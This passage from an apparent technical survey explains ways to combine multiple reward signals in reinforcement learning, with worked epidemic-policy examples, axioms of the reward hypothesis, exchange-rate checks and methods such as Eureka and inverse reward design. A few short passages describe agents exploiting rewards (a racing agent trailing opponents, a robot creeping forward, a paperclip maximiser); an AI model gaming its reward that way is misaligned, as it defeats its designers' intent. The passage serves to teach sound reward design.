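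The argument about the car is the strongest, but it is a practical reason to keep the signals separate during training. It does not show that one number cannot represent the goal at any given moment. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a reward vector also needs a combination rule, because it still has to make decisions based on that vector. Silver and colleagues offered the pebble collector as an illustration of what might happen, and no experiment has shown that such a simple reward leads to general intelligence.

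### The conditions for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories, the full records of what the agent observed and did. A reward that represents the goal exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. For any prospects X, Y and Z:

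1. Completeness: the designer prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them. Being unable to compare them is not an option.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: the preference between X and Y stays the same if a coin toss decides whether the designer gets the chosen prospect or Z, however biased the coin.
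4. Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They guarantee a number $u(h)$ for each whole history $h$, such that the designer always prefers the prospect with the higher expected value of $u$. The fifth makes it possible to split that number into rewards for single steps:

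$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ added at the start, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that can vary from step to step. Without the fifth axiom, the reward for a step might depend on everything that happened before it.

A designer can have several goals without breaking an axiom. Bowling and colleagues consider a taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer can rank every prospect consistently, a single reward can represent that ranking. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs this reward from the designer's preferences, though forming those preferences is the difficult part.

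*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) considers what the axioms exclude. Abel also worked on the theorem, so this interpretation comes from within the same group. Completeness excludes the view that happiness and justice cannot be weighed against each other. Independence excludes some common attitudes to risk, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11 per cent chance too. Abel and colleagues recommend checking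 what a reward leaves out and considering other ways to express goals, such as constraints, but they do not advise giving up rewards.

### Weighted sums

An example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a government tests four epidemic policies in a simulator, which scores each from 0 to 1 on health and income. Policy A closes almost everything, B closes almost nothing, and C and D lie in between.

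| Policy | Health | Income |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.30 |

All four are Pareto-optimal within this set, since moving from any one to another improves one signal and worsens the other. A weighted sum of $m$ signals is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i r_i$$

If the weights on health and income add up to 1, the totals are:

| Policy | Health weight 0.3 | Health weight 0.5 | Health weight 0.7 |
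|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.355 | 0.525 | 0.695 |
| B | 0.695 | 0.525 | 0.355 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.405 | 0.475 | 0.545 |

B wins when the weight on health is below 0.5, and A wins when it is above 0.5. C and D never win, because on a graph of health against income they lie below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum always has its maximum on the outer edge of the plotted points. A designer who gradually adjusts the weight to find a compromise will see the policy jump from one extreme to the other. Even if C scored 0.53 on both signals, just above the line, it would win only for weights between about 0.494 and 0.506.

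A weighted sum assumes a fixed exchange rate between the signals, no matter how much of each the agent already has. Economists call goods that trade off this way perfect substitutes. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) contrasts them with left and right shoes, since extra right shoes are almost worthless without extra left ones. A fixed rate is reasonable for two costs in dollars, but it is harder to defend for health and income, because losing the last tenth of an income hurts far more than losing the first tenth.

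Weighted sums remain popular partly because they are easy to calculate. A program can combine the signals at each step and add up the results, or total each signal first and then combine the totals, and it will get the same answer. The same is true of averages over episodes, so the program can combine the signals whenever is convenient.

Designers can get a similar effect by giving each task only one signal, chosen at random, with the weights as probabilities. This avoids adding signals on different scales. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in training speech synthesisers, with signals for similarity to a speaker's voice, intelligibility and sound quality. It reports faster and more stable learning when each signal was divided by its standard deviation and all three were added. One likely reason is that the random method ignores two of the three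 signals in every group of attempts.

### Products and geometric means

Multiplying the signals favours balanced policies:

$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad R = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i\Big)^{1/m}$$

The second version is the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the product of the signals. The product is 0.25 for C, 0.195 for D and 0.095 for A and B, so C wins. A 10 per cent improvement in one signal has the same effect as a 10 per cent improvement in any other, although it is a larger absolute change when the signal is already high. Changing a signal's units therefore does not affect the ranking. For example, reporting income in cents instead of dollars multiplies every product by 100.

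Changing the zero point does affect the ranking. If the simulator added 5 to every score, the product would be 30.25 for C, the compromise, and about 30.35 for A and B, so C would rank below them. The rule therefore suits signals for which zero means a complete absence of something, but not signals that can be negative, since two bad scores of −2 and −3 multiply to a good score of 6.

The product and the geometric mean rank single outcomes in the same way, but they can treat risk differently. Suppose one policy always scores 0.6 on both signals, and another scores 1 on both in half of its episodes and 0 on both in the rest. The steady policy has a lower average product than the erratic one (0.36 against 0.5) but a higher average geometric mean (0.6 against 0.5). A designer who leaves out the root therefore favours the erratic policy, perhaps unintentionally.

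A product can also make learning difficult, because a score of zero on one signal removes any reward for progress on the others. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer science questions correctly and in a set format. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the rewards raised the share of correctly formatted answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, from 37 to 77 per cent, while multiplying them raised it only to 38 per cent. If both signals are yes/no, a wrong answer earns nothing for good formatting under multiplication, which may explain the difference. However, the product did better than the sum on GPQA for a different model of the same size, so the experiments do not show that either rule is generally better.

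### The minimum

The minimum treats the signals like left and right shoes, so that only the scarcer one counts:

$$R = \min(r_1,\dots,r_m)$$

C again scores highest, at 0.50, followed by D at 0.30 and A and B at 0.10. This rule suits a system that is only as good as its weakest part, such as a bridge whose strong cables can't make up for a very weak one.

Scoring a policy by its lowest signal ignores all the others. A policy scoring 0.5 and 0.5 ties with one scoring 0.5 and 1, although the second is better. Adding a small multiple of the average breaks such ties. If one signal can never rise above a low value, the minimum is stuck at that value and the agent has no incentive to improve the other signals. The minimum also depends on the signals' scales. Doubling all the income scores gives C a minimum of 0.50 and D a minimum of 0.60, so D ranks higher.

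Designers can choose something between an average and a minimum. One such formula is

$$R_k = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-k r_i}\Big), \qquad k>0$$

It approaches the average as $k$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $k$ grows. In the epidemic example, C scores highest once $k$ exceeds about 0.28. A slight preference for balance is enough because C lies just below the line between A and B.

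### Average returns and single episodes

Suppose the government tosses a fair coin at the start of each epidemic to choose between A and B, and follows that choice until the epidemic ends. Over many epidemics, it averages 0.525 on both health and income, which is better than C on both signals. But in every epidemic, either incomes or people's health would be ruined.

Whether the coin toss is better than C depends on whether the rule $f$ combines the signals' average returns, $f(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}])$, or the returns within each episode before averaging, $\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{r})]$.

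| Rule | Coin toss | C |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights, either way | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Product of the average returns | 0.276 | 0.250 |
| Average of each episode's product | 0.095 | 0.250 |
| Minimum of the average returns | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Average of each episode's minimum | 0.100 | 0.500 |

The right choice depends on whether a good episode makes up for a bad one. A delivery company that cares about its total profit and punctuality over a year can use averages. A hospital usually can't, because one patient's good glucose control doesn't help another patient. Similarly, people who go through one epidemic under B gain nothing from the government's stricter response to the next.

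A programmer who means to optimise the product of the signals' averages can easily optimise the average of their products by accident. The basic training formula uses one score per episode, so a program that multiplies the signals at the end of each episode optimises the average of the products. To optimise the product of the averages, the program must estimate those averages across many episodes.

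Taking the product of the average returns breaks the independence axiom. A and B have the same product, 0.095, so independence requires a coin toss between them to be worth 0.095 as well, but the product of the average returns for the coin toss is 0.276. This means no single reward can reproduce that ranking. Applying the product to each episode instead satisfies the first four axioms, because every history gets a number and the designer prefers a higher expected value.

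It may be impossible to split a score based on an episode's totals into rewards for single steps. If an agent scores (1, 0) on one step and (0, 1) on the next, the product of its totals is 1, but the product at each step is 0. Multiplying the signals at every step would therefore reward the agent only for steps on which it scores on both. To avoid this, the program can give the whole reward at the end of the episode and include the running totals in the state, so that the policy can depend on which signal is behind.

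Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with a penalty for variance. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1, which is better if the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean total. A policy can do this only if its state includes the first reward.

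### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

A constraint sets a level that one signal must reach, and the agent maximises another signal subject to it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{income}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{health}] \ge 0.6$$

Of the four policies, only A and D meet this constraint, and D has the higher income. The rule assumes that the threshold is meaningful and that health above it has no extra value. It suits legal limits and minimum standards of service.

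Training can't usually compare a complete list of policies, so a common method uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price for falling short:

$$L = \mathbb{E}[\text{income}] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[\text{health}] - 0.6), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(0.6-\mathbb{E}[\text{health}])\big)$$

The program alternates between training the policy to raise $L$ with the weight on health held fixed and adjusting that weight. It raises the weight if average health is below 0.6 and lowers it if average health is above 0.6. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

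For any fixed $\lambda$, however, $L$ is a weighted sum, so it cannot select D. It selects B when $\lambda$ is below 1 and A when $\lambda$ is above 1. As a result, $\lambda$ keeps crossing 1 and the policy swings between A and B. Following A about 59 per cent of the time and B the rest gives average health of 0.6 and average income of 0.45. This meets the constraint with more income than D, but about 41 per cent of epidemics end with health at 0.10. If the designers stop training and keep only the latest policy, they get either A or B. The swings are less of a problem when the available policies form a smooth curve that bulges outwards, because each value of $\lambda$ then corresponds to a different compromise.

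As Bowling and colleagues show, a constraint on averages can break both independence and continuity. For example, among the four policies, D is better than C because C misses the threshold. If a fair coin decides whether the government follows its choice or A, choosing C gives average scores of 0.725 on health and 0.30 on income, and choosing D gives 0.80 and 0.20. Both now meet the constraint, so C becomes the better choice, which breaks independence.

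Continuity fails because the constraint creates a jump in the ranking. A ranks below D but above C. A lottery between D and C ranks below A when the chance of D is less than two-thirds, because it misses the threshold. At two-thirds or more, the lottery meets the threshold and ranks above A, with an average income of at least 0.30 compared with A's 0.10. No lottery between D and C is therefore exactly as good as A.

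If no policy can reach the threshold, the weight on health rises without limit and income stops mattering. Designers can check whether the threshold is attainable by first training a policy on health alone and seeing how high health gets.

### Strict priorities

A strict priority (lexicographic) order ranks policies by the most important signal and uses the next signal only to break ties. If health comes first, A wins, and it would still win against a policy with health of 0.949 and perfect income. Exact ties almost never occur when signals vary continuously, so the lower-priority signals usually have no influence.

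A threshold makes the rule more practical. Pihlakas describes a proposal in which safety comes first only until it reaches a set level. After that, performance determines the choice. With a health threshold of 0.6, A and D tie on health, and D wins on income. Unlike a constraint, this rule still ranks the options when none of them meets the threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, A wins because it comes closest.

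Pihlakas suggests treating some safety goals as soft constraints, with penalties that grow exponentially as the agent moves further outside the limit. The agent can then accept small violations in exchange for better performance, but even unlimited performance gains cannot easily outweigh large violations. Designers can also give safety goals as a group priority over performance, while allowing trade-offs among the safety goals.

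Writing such a rule as a reward is easy to get wrong. The developers of *EvoIdeator* (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write research proposals, which another model checked against nine yes/no criteria. Five were primary, including feasibility and sound methods, and four were secondary, including writing and innovation. If $p$ is the number of primary criteria that a proposal met and $s$ the number of secondary ones, the reward as printed is

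$$R = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 4\\ p+s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7 points, while one that meets all five primary criteria earns only 5. The rule can therefore reward a proposal for staying below the threshold, where all nine criteria count equally, which is the opposite of giving the primary criteria priority. A score of $5p+s$, where $p$ and $s$ are the numbers of primary and secondary criteria met, would give the primary criteria strict priority. One more primary criterion would always outweigh all four secondary ones, and the two proposals would earn 19 and 25 points.

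The flaw may have had little practical effect, because few proposals seem to have reached the threshold. In tests, the trained model's first drafts met about 1.5 primary criteria on average, and its revised drafts about 3.2. The reward therefore probably acted as a plain sum most of the time, which makes it doubtful that the model complied poorly with length limits because the primary criteria had priority, as the paper suggests.

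### Gates

A gate counts the extras only if the main goal is met in that episode. If $g$ is 1 when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails, and $a_i$ are the auxiliary signals, a simple version is

$$R = g\,\Big(1+\sum_i w_i a_i\Big)$$

If success means health of at least 0.6 and income is the extra, with a weight of 1, D earns 1.30, A earns 1.10, and B and C earn nothing. The coin toss between A and B earns 0.55 on average, so unlike the constraint on averages, this gate does not favour mixing the extremes.

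The exact formula also matters. If income were added to the health score once health reached 0.6, A would score 1.05 and D 0.95, so A would win. The gate would then control when income counts, but health and income would still trade off above the threshold.

Gating an auxiliary reward on success suits qualities that have no value otherwise, such as a short answer or a fast delivery. It also prevents the problem Li and colleagues found with small auxiliary weights under GRPO, because a short wrong answer earns no more than a long wrong one.

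A reward given only above a threshold offers the agent no guidance until it first succeeds. A robot that almost reaches its destination earns as little as one that never moves. Designers can add a separate reward for progress towards the main goal, or start with easier tasks. Small measurement errors also matter more near a sharp threshold. If the health threshold is 0.6, a score of 0.599 earns nothing and 0.601 earns the full reward, so noise in the health signal can reverse the ranking of two nearly identical policies.

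### Diminishing returns and target ranges

A designer can give each extra unit of a signal less value than the one before by transforming the signal before adding:

$$R = \sum_i w_i f(r_i), \qquad f(r)=\sqrt r \ \text{ or } \ \ln r$$

With square roots and equal weights, C scores 1.41, D scores 1.35, and A and B score 1.29. Logarithms give the same ranking as the product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Both rules suit open-ended goals such as income, where more is always better but each further gain matters less.

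Other quantities have an ideal range. A person can have too much glucose in the blood as well as too little, and a robot can grip an egg too hard. For a target range from $\ell$ to $u$, a simple reward is

$$f(x) = -\max(0,\ell-x)-\max(0,x-u)$$

A reward term can be zero inside a target range and fall on either side of it. The agent then gains nothing by pushing the quantity further once it is inside the range. This removes a reason for extreme behaviour, if the range is right and the signal measures what the designer intended.

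Pihlakas built small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle such goals. In one, an agent collects food. In others, it has to keep food, or both food and drink, within a healthy range, sometimes while also collecting gold and silver with diminishing returns. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between episodes. For the trained agents, it gives the best result from nine combinations of three standard algorithms and three network designs.

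| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Also collect gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Also collect gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

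GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, collected food as well as the hand-written rules did. When the goal was to keep food within a range, neither it nor the trained agents did better than random moves. The hand-written rules show that the task is possible, so the failures came from learning. A combination rule can express the right goal and still be hard for an agent to learn to satisfy.

The trained agents had about a million steps of practice, and Pihlakas repeated each experiment 100 times. There is much less evidence about GPT-4o-mini, which had one practice episode of 400 steps and one test episode for each task. Its scores are weak evidence of how current language models would do. Pihlakas also saw some trained agents succeed in 95 per cent of trials and fail badly in the other 5 per cent, so it is worth looking at single episodes as well as averages.

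A target range for one quantity does not protect others. In another of the grid worlds, food grows back slowly and disappears for good if the agent eats it too fast. The hand-written rules accounted for the agent's food intake but not for the supply, which needed its own signal, and scored only 0.64. Random moves scored 9.04 because the agent took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread.

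Pihlakas argues that balanced, bounded goals help against Goodhart's law, and that agents should not be able to exploit the scoring in these grid worlds. That is plausible in such simple worlds, but a bounded signal is not always safe. The speed reward for Bora's walking robot peaked at the target speed, but the robot still learned to creep forward when it should have stood still.

### Separate policies

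Designers can train several policies and choose or mix them later, instead of choosing one rule before training. Vamplew and colleagues favour this approach because it lets people compare trade-offs and change their minds. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of their argument, describes a cycle in which the agent learns policies for all the preferences its users might have and follows one, then an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the choice. With the four epidemic policies, a government could start with C and switch to D if hospitals began to fill up. This requires a training method that finds both C and D, and training many policies can be expensive.

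Training one policy for each signal and mixing them takes less compute. Tossing a coin between A and B at the start of each episode gives average returns exactly halfway between theirs, but mixing their actions within an episode may not. A government that closed everything one week and reopened it the next could lose income during each closure and let infections return during each reopening, ending up worse than C on both signals.

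Liang and colleagues apply the idea to language models with a method called PRISM. It trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that learns to fail on at least one of them. All of these share the same network, and a different prefix in the input tells the network which policy to follow. To choose the next word, the program combines the scores $z$ that the policies give to each possible word:

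$$z = \sum_{k}\alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k\alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ set the influence of each positive policy, and $\gamma$ (not a discount factor here) sets how strongly the program avoids words that the negative policy favours. The designers can change these values without retraining.

The paper's title advises against mixing rewards, but its own derivation shows that the ideal mixed policy is

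$$\pi^*(o\mid q) \propto \mu(o\mid q)\,\exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma\psi\Big]\Big)$$

where $\mu(o\mid q)$ is the probability that a reference policy gives answer $o$ to question $q$, $\eta$ controls how far the new policy may move from it, and $\psi$ is large when any reward is low. The bracket contains a weighted sum of the rewards, with a penalty for failing on any of them. Mixing policies therefore still involves fixed exchange rates between the rewards. What changes is how the network learns, and when the designers have to choose the weights. Combining scores one word at a time also only approximates this formula, which applies to whole answers.

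The table gives the percentage of GPQA answers that were both correct and in the right format.

| Model | Before training | Sum | Product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.0 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.5 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

PRISM did best each time, but its lead shrank to about 1 point for the largest model. Most of the large gain for the DeepSeek model came from formatting. With PRISM, 81 per cent of the model's answers had the right format, against 28 per cent for the next best method, while accuracy rose only from 31 to 33 per cent. One of the paper's headline results, a lead of 8.0 points in the overall score for Qwen2.5-1.5B, appears to be an error, because averaging the individual results gives a lead of about 2.6.

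Changing the weights after training had the intended effect in a test with software tools. Each policy improved its own measure when Liang and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Every added policy requires more memory and computation, and they tested the method only on language models with up to 3 billion parameters, not on agents in simulators.

### Matching the rule to the goal

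| Kind of goal | Suitable rule | Choice in the epidemic example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals trade off at a fixed rate, such as two costs in dollars | Weighted sum | A or B | Skips compromises and jumps between extremes |
| Every signal matters, and equal percentage gains are equally valuable | Product or geometric mean | C | Depends on the zero point, and one zero hides all other progress |
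| The result is only as good as its weakest part | Minimum | C | Ignores improvements elsewhere |
| One signal must reach a set level on average | Constraint with a Lagrange multiplier | D, or a mix of A and B if mixing is acceptable | Can allow very bad single episodes |
| One goal outranks all others | Strict priority, preferably with a threshold | A, or D with a threshold of 0.6 | Lower goals may never count |
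| Extras are worthless unless the main goal is met | Gate on each episode | D | Gives no guidance before the first success |
| More is better, but matters less and less | Square root or logarithm before adding | C | The shape of the curve is itself a value judgement |
| Too much is as harmful as too little | Target range | C or D, if both signals should be at least 0.3 | A wrong range or a flawed signal still misleads |
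| Preferences differ between users or will change | Separate policies | Any of the four, if training finds them all | Expensive, and mixed actions can work badly together |

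## Where the weights come from

Nearly every combination rule contains numbers that someone must set, such as the weights in a sum, the threshold in a constraint or the ends of a target range. Researchers usually choose these numbers by judgement, train a policy, watch what it does and adjust them. Other methods derive the numbers from people's choices between finished policies, from code written by a language model or from user feedback.

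### Setting weights by hand

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned from a weighted sum of many signals. As Mathewson (2024) recounts in *The Reward Problem*, Dota experts chose the signals and weights at the start of the project, and the team reported changing them only a handful of times. The experts relied partly on their opinion of what mattered and partly on results. An agent that earned reward only for winning learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while partway through. The weights were therefore mainly an aid to learning. The true objective was to win, which can be measured exactly, so the team could always check whether the weighted sum was helping.

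The reward for Sony's Gran Turismo racing agent, published in 2022, needed more revision. The agent earned reward for progress around the track and lost some for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, because this made plenty of progress without risking a collision. The researchers therefore added a reward for overtaking. They also wanted the agent to race fairly, but the rules of sportsmanship are too vague for a program to check exactly.

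*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Serena Booth and colleagues (2023), reports that 92 per cent of the researchers and practitioners surveyed designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said the results were less than optimal. Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one place and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The experts assigned a reward to each combination of hunger and thirst, trained an agent and revised the rewards.

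Many of the designers scored each situation by how good it seemed, but training maximises the total over an episode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step is worth 1 if the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 if it is only hungry and −1 if it is both. A full round takes 20 steps: 10 eating, when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 5 walking to the water hungry and thirsty, and 5 walking back hungry. The average is 0.375 a step. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats averages about 0.5, so training would favour that behaviour even though the scores rank the situations sensibly.

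Booth and colleagues also found that experts can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. The reward may then work badly with another algorithm, or with the same algorithm at different settings. A team that changes its algorithm may therefore need new weights even though its goal is the same.

### The exchange-rate check

Some bad weights are easy to find with arithmetic. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to published research on self-driving cars. One check calculates how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked.

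Suppose the reward is +1 per kilometre and −500 per crash, and a parked car earns nothing. If the car crashes $p$ times per kilometre, driving earns an average of

$$1 - 500p$$

per kilometre, which is positive when $p$ is below 1 in 500. The agent therefore prefers driving to staying parked whenever it crashes less than once in 500 km. American drivers have very roughly one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, so this reward would approve of a car that crashes about 1,600 times as often. Knox and colleagues found the same kind of error in published rewards, some of which favoured driving at crash rates far above their estimate for drunk teenagers.

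The designers should repeat the question for every pair of signals. If the car also loses 2 points each time it brakes hard and 0.1 for each minute it is late, the weights imply these trades:

| Pair of signals | Trade at which the reward is indifferent |
|---|---|
| Crashes and distance | One crash for 500 km of driving |
| Crashes and lateness | One crash to avoid 5,000 minutes of delay, about three and a half days |
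| Crashes and hard braking | One crash to avoid braking hard 250 times |
| Hard braking and lateness | Braking hard once to save 20 minutes |

The third trade is the most alarming, because it means the car should brake hard only if doing so lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 250. Someone could easily choose 500 and 2 as weights without noticing that they imply this rule, which nobody would choose deliberately.

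1. Convert the weights back to real units. If a program divides each signal by its standard deviation, divide the weight by the same number.
2. For each pair, calculate how much of one signal makes up for one unit of the other.
3. Ask people who know the field, and people who would live with the results, whether they accept the trade.
4. If they reject it, change the weight. If they reject every fixed rate, change the combination rule.

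In a weighted sum of $m$ signals, $m-1$ exchange rates determine all the others. Asking people about every pair is still useful, because their answers may contradict each other. Someone might equate one crash with a million kilometres and one kilometre with 10 minutes of delay, which implies that a crash equals 10 million minutes, but then equate a crash with only a million minutes. Under other rules for combining signals, the exchange rate changes with the situation. If the reward is the product of health and income, a small gain in health is worth a gain in income about a tenth as large under policy A from the epidemic example, and 9.5 times as large under policy B.

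Correcting a weight can make learning harder. If the designers would accept one crash per million kilometres, the penalty should be a million points. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large it will quickly learn to stay parked. Designers may keep penalties low for this reason, but then they are using the same number both to express a preference and to help the agent learn. As with the walking robot, they can start with a low penalty and raise it later, as long as the final weights pass the check.

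### Choosing among finished policies

People often find it easier to judge results than weights. Designers can compute many policies with different trade-offs, show what each one achieves and let people choose. Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this decision support.

Training with many different weights is the simplest way to produce the options, but in the epidemic example it finds only the extremes, A and B. Sweeping a threshold finds all four policies. The program looks for the highest income among policies that reach a set level of health, then raises that level:

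| Minimum health | Best policy | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | C | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | D | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | A | 0.10 |

This works if the program compares complete policies. Training with a Lagrange multiplier can still swing between A and B.

Choosing between policies also lets people express preferences that no set of weights can represent. Suppose a health minister prefers C to both A and B. No weighted sum ranks C first, so a program that inferred weights from the minister's answers would treat those answers as mistakes, even though it is reasonable to want a compromise.

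The number of options grows quickly with the number of signals. If every signal except the one being maximised has ten threshold levels, two signals need 10 training runs and five need 10,000. Nobody can compare 10,000 policies, so the program has to show people a few pairs and use their choices to narrow the search. People also see only what the simulator reports, so if the reward vector omits the loneliness that a lockdown causes, a minister who chooses from the table will probably overlook it.

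### Reward code written by language models

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates trial and error. It gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a description of the task.

1. The language model writes 16 candidate reward functions as computer code, including the signals, their scales and their weights.
2. The program trains a policy on each candidate.
3. A separate measure of success, which a person has defined, scores the policies.
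4. The language model reads the best candidate's scores and a record of how each reward term changed during training, then writes 16 new versions.

Over 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. Part of the advantage may come from the program trying 80 candidates over five rounds. The results also do not show that GPT-4 knew what people wanted, because a person had already decided that by defining the measure of success. Any flaw in that measure affects the whole search.

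Later methods address this in different ways. REvolve (2025), by Hazra and colleagues, uses people's judgements of the resulting behaviour to decide which reward functions survive. This suits tasks like driving, where success is hard to define. R* (2025), by Pengyi Li and colleagues, searches for the structure of the reward first and then tunes its numbers. Language models write several programs that compare stretches of behaviour, and the tuning uses comparisons on which these programs agree. This reduces the need for human labels, but programs written by similar models may agree because they share a mistake. In SocialRL, a language model writes new criteria as the conversation develops, so there is no single list of exchange rates to check beforehand. Code like Eureka's is easier to inspect, and the exchange-rate check applies to it as it does to human-written code.

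### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers choose weights with particular situations in mind, and their numbers may mean little elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as a clue to the true objective. They assume that the designer picked weights that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If $w^*$ are the true weights, the probability of the designer writing $\tilde w$ is

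$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^*\!\cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ lists how much of each signal a policy trained on $\tilde w$ collects in the training environment, and a larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*)\,P(w^*)$$

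"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt but forgot that the world might contain lava. If there was no lava during training, every policy collected zero lava, so the true weight on lava had no effect on which reward weights $\tilde w$ the designer would write. The written reward therefore gives the robot no information about the true weight on lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

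Suppose a route through two squares of lava saves 10 points of travel time, and the true weight on lava is equally likely to be −20, 0 or +20 per square. A robot that takes the written reward literally assumes the weight is zero and crosses. A robot that maximises the average reward over the three possibilities also crosses, because the weights average to zero. A cautious robot plans for the worst case, a net loss of 30 points, and goes around. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this kind of cautious planning avoided the lava.

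The same caution would stop a robot from using a harmless new bridge. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to consider the behaviour that each alternative reward would have produced. It assumes that designers choose rewards that work in the training environment, but some experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study wrote rewards that failed there. If a designer was less careful than the method assumes, the robot will rely too heavily on a bad reward.

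### A network that learns the combination

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton proposed that a neural network should choose and combine the reward signals. They expect future agents to learn mainly by acting in the world over months or years. In their view, rewards based on experts' opinions of an action limit such agents, because an expert may not recognise a strategy better than their own. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure an action's consequences. A report from someone who ate a cake is grounded, for example, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe.

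The world supplies many such signals, including costs, exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. A user might say "improve my fitness", and the network would return a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. In symbols, with $f_\phi$ for the network, $\mathbf r_t$ for the signals, $g$ for the user's stated goal and $U$ for the user's feedback, one way to write the proposal is

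$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t f_\phi(\mathbf r_t, g)\Big], \qquad \phi^* = \arg\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid \pi_\phi\big]$$

The agent learns to maximise the network's reward, while user feedback trains the network to produce rewards that lead to satisfied users. If the network at first rewards only steps, and the user walks so much that they sleep badly and complain, the network can shift weight to sleep. Silver and Sutton expect a little human feedback to direct a lot of learning this way.

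They present this as a possible safety benefit. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people revise each other's targets when they notice someone gaming them, and concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. The essay only sketches the reward network and reports no experiment on it.

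### Byrnes's objection

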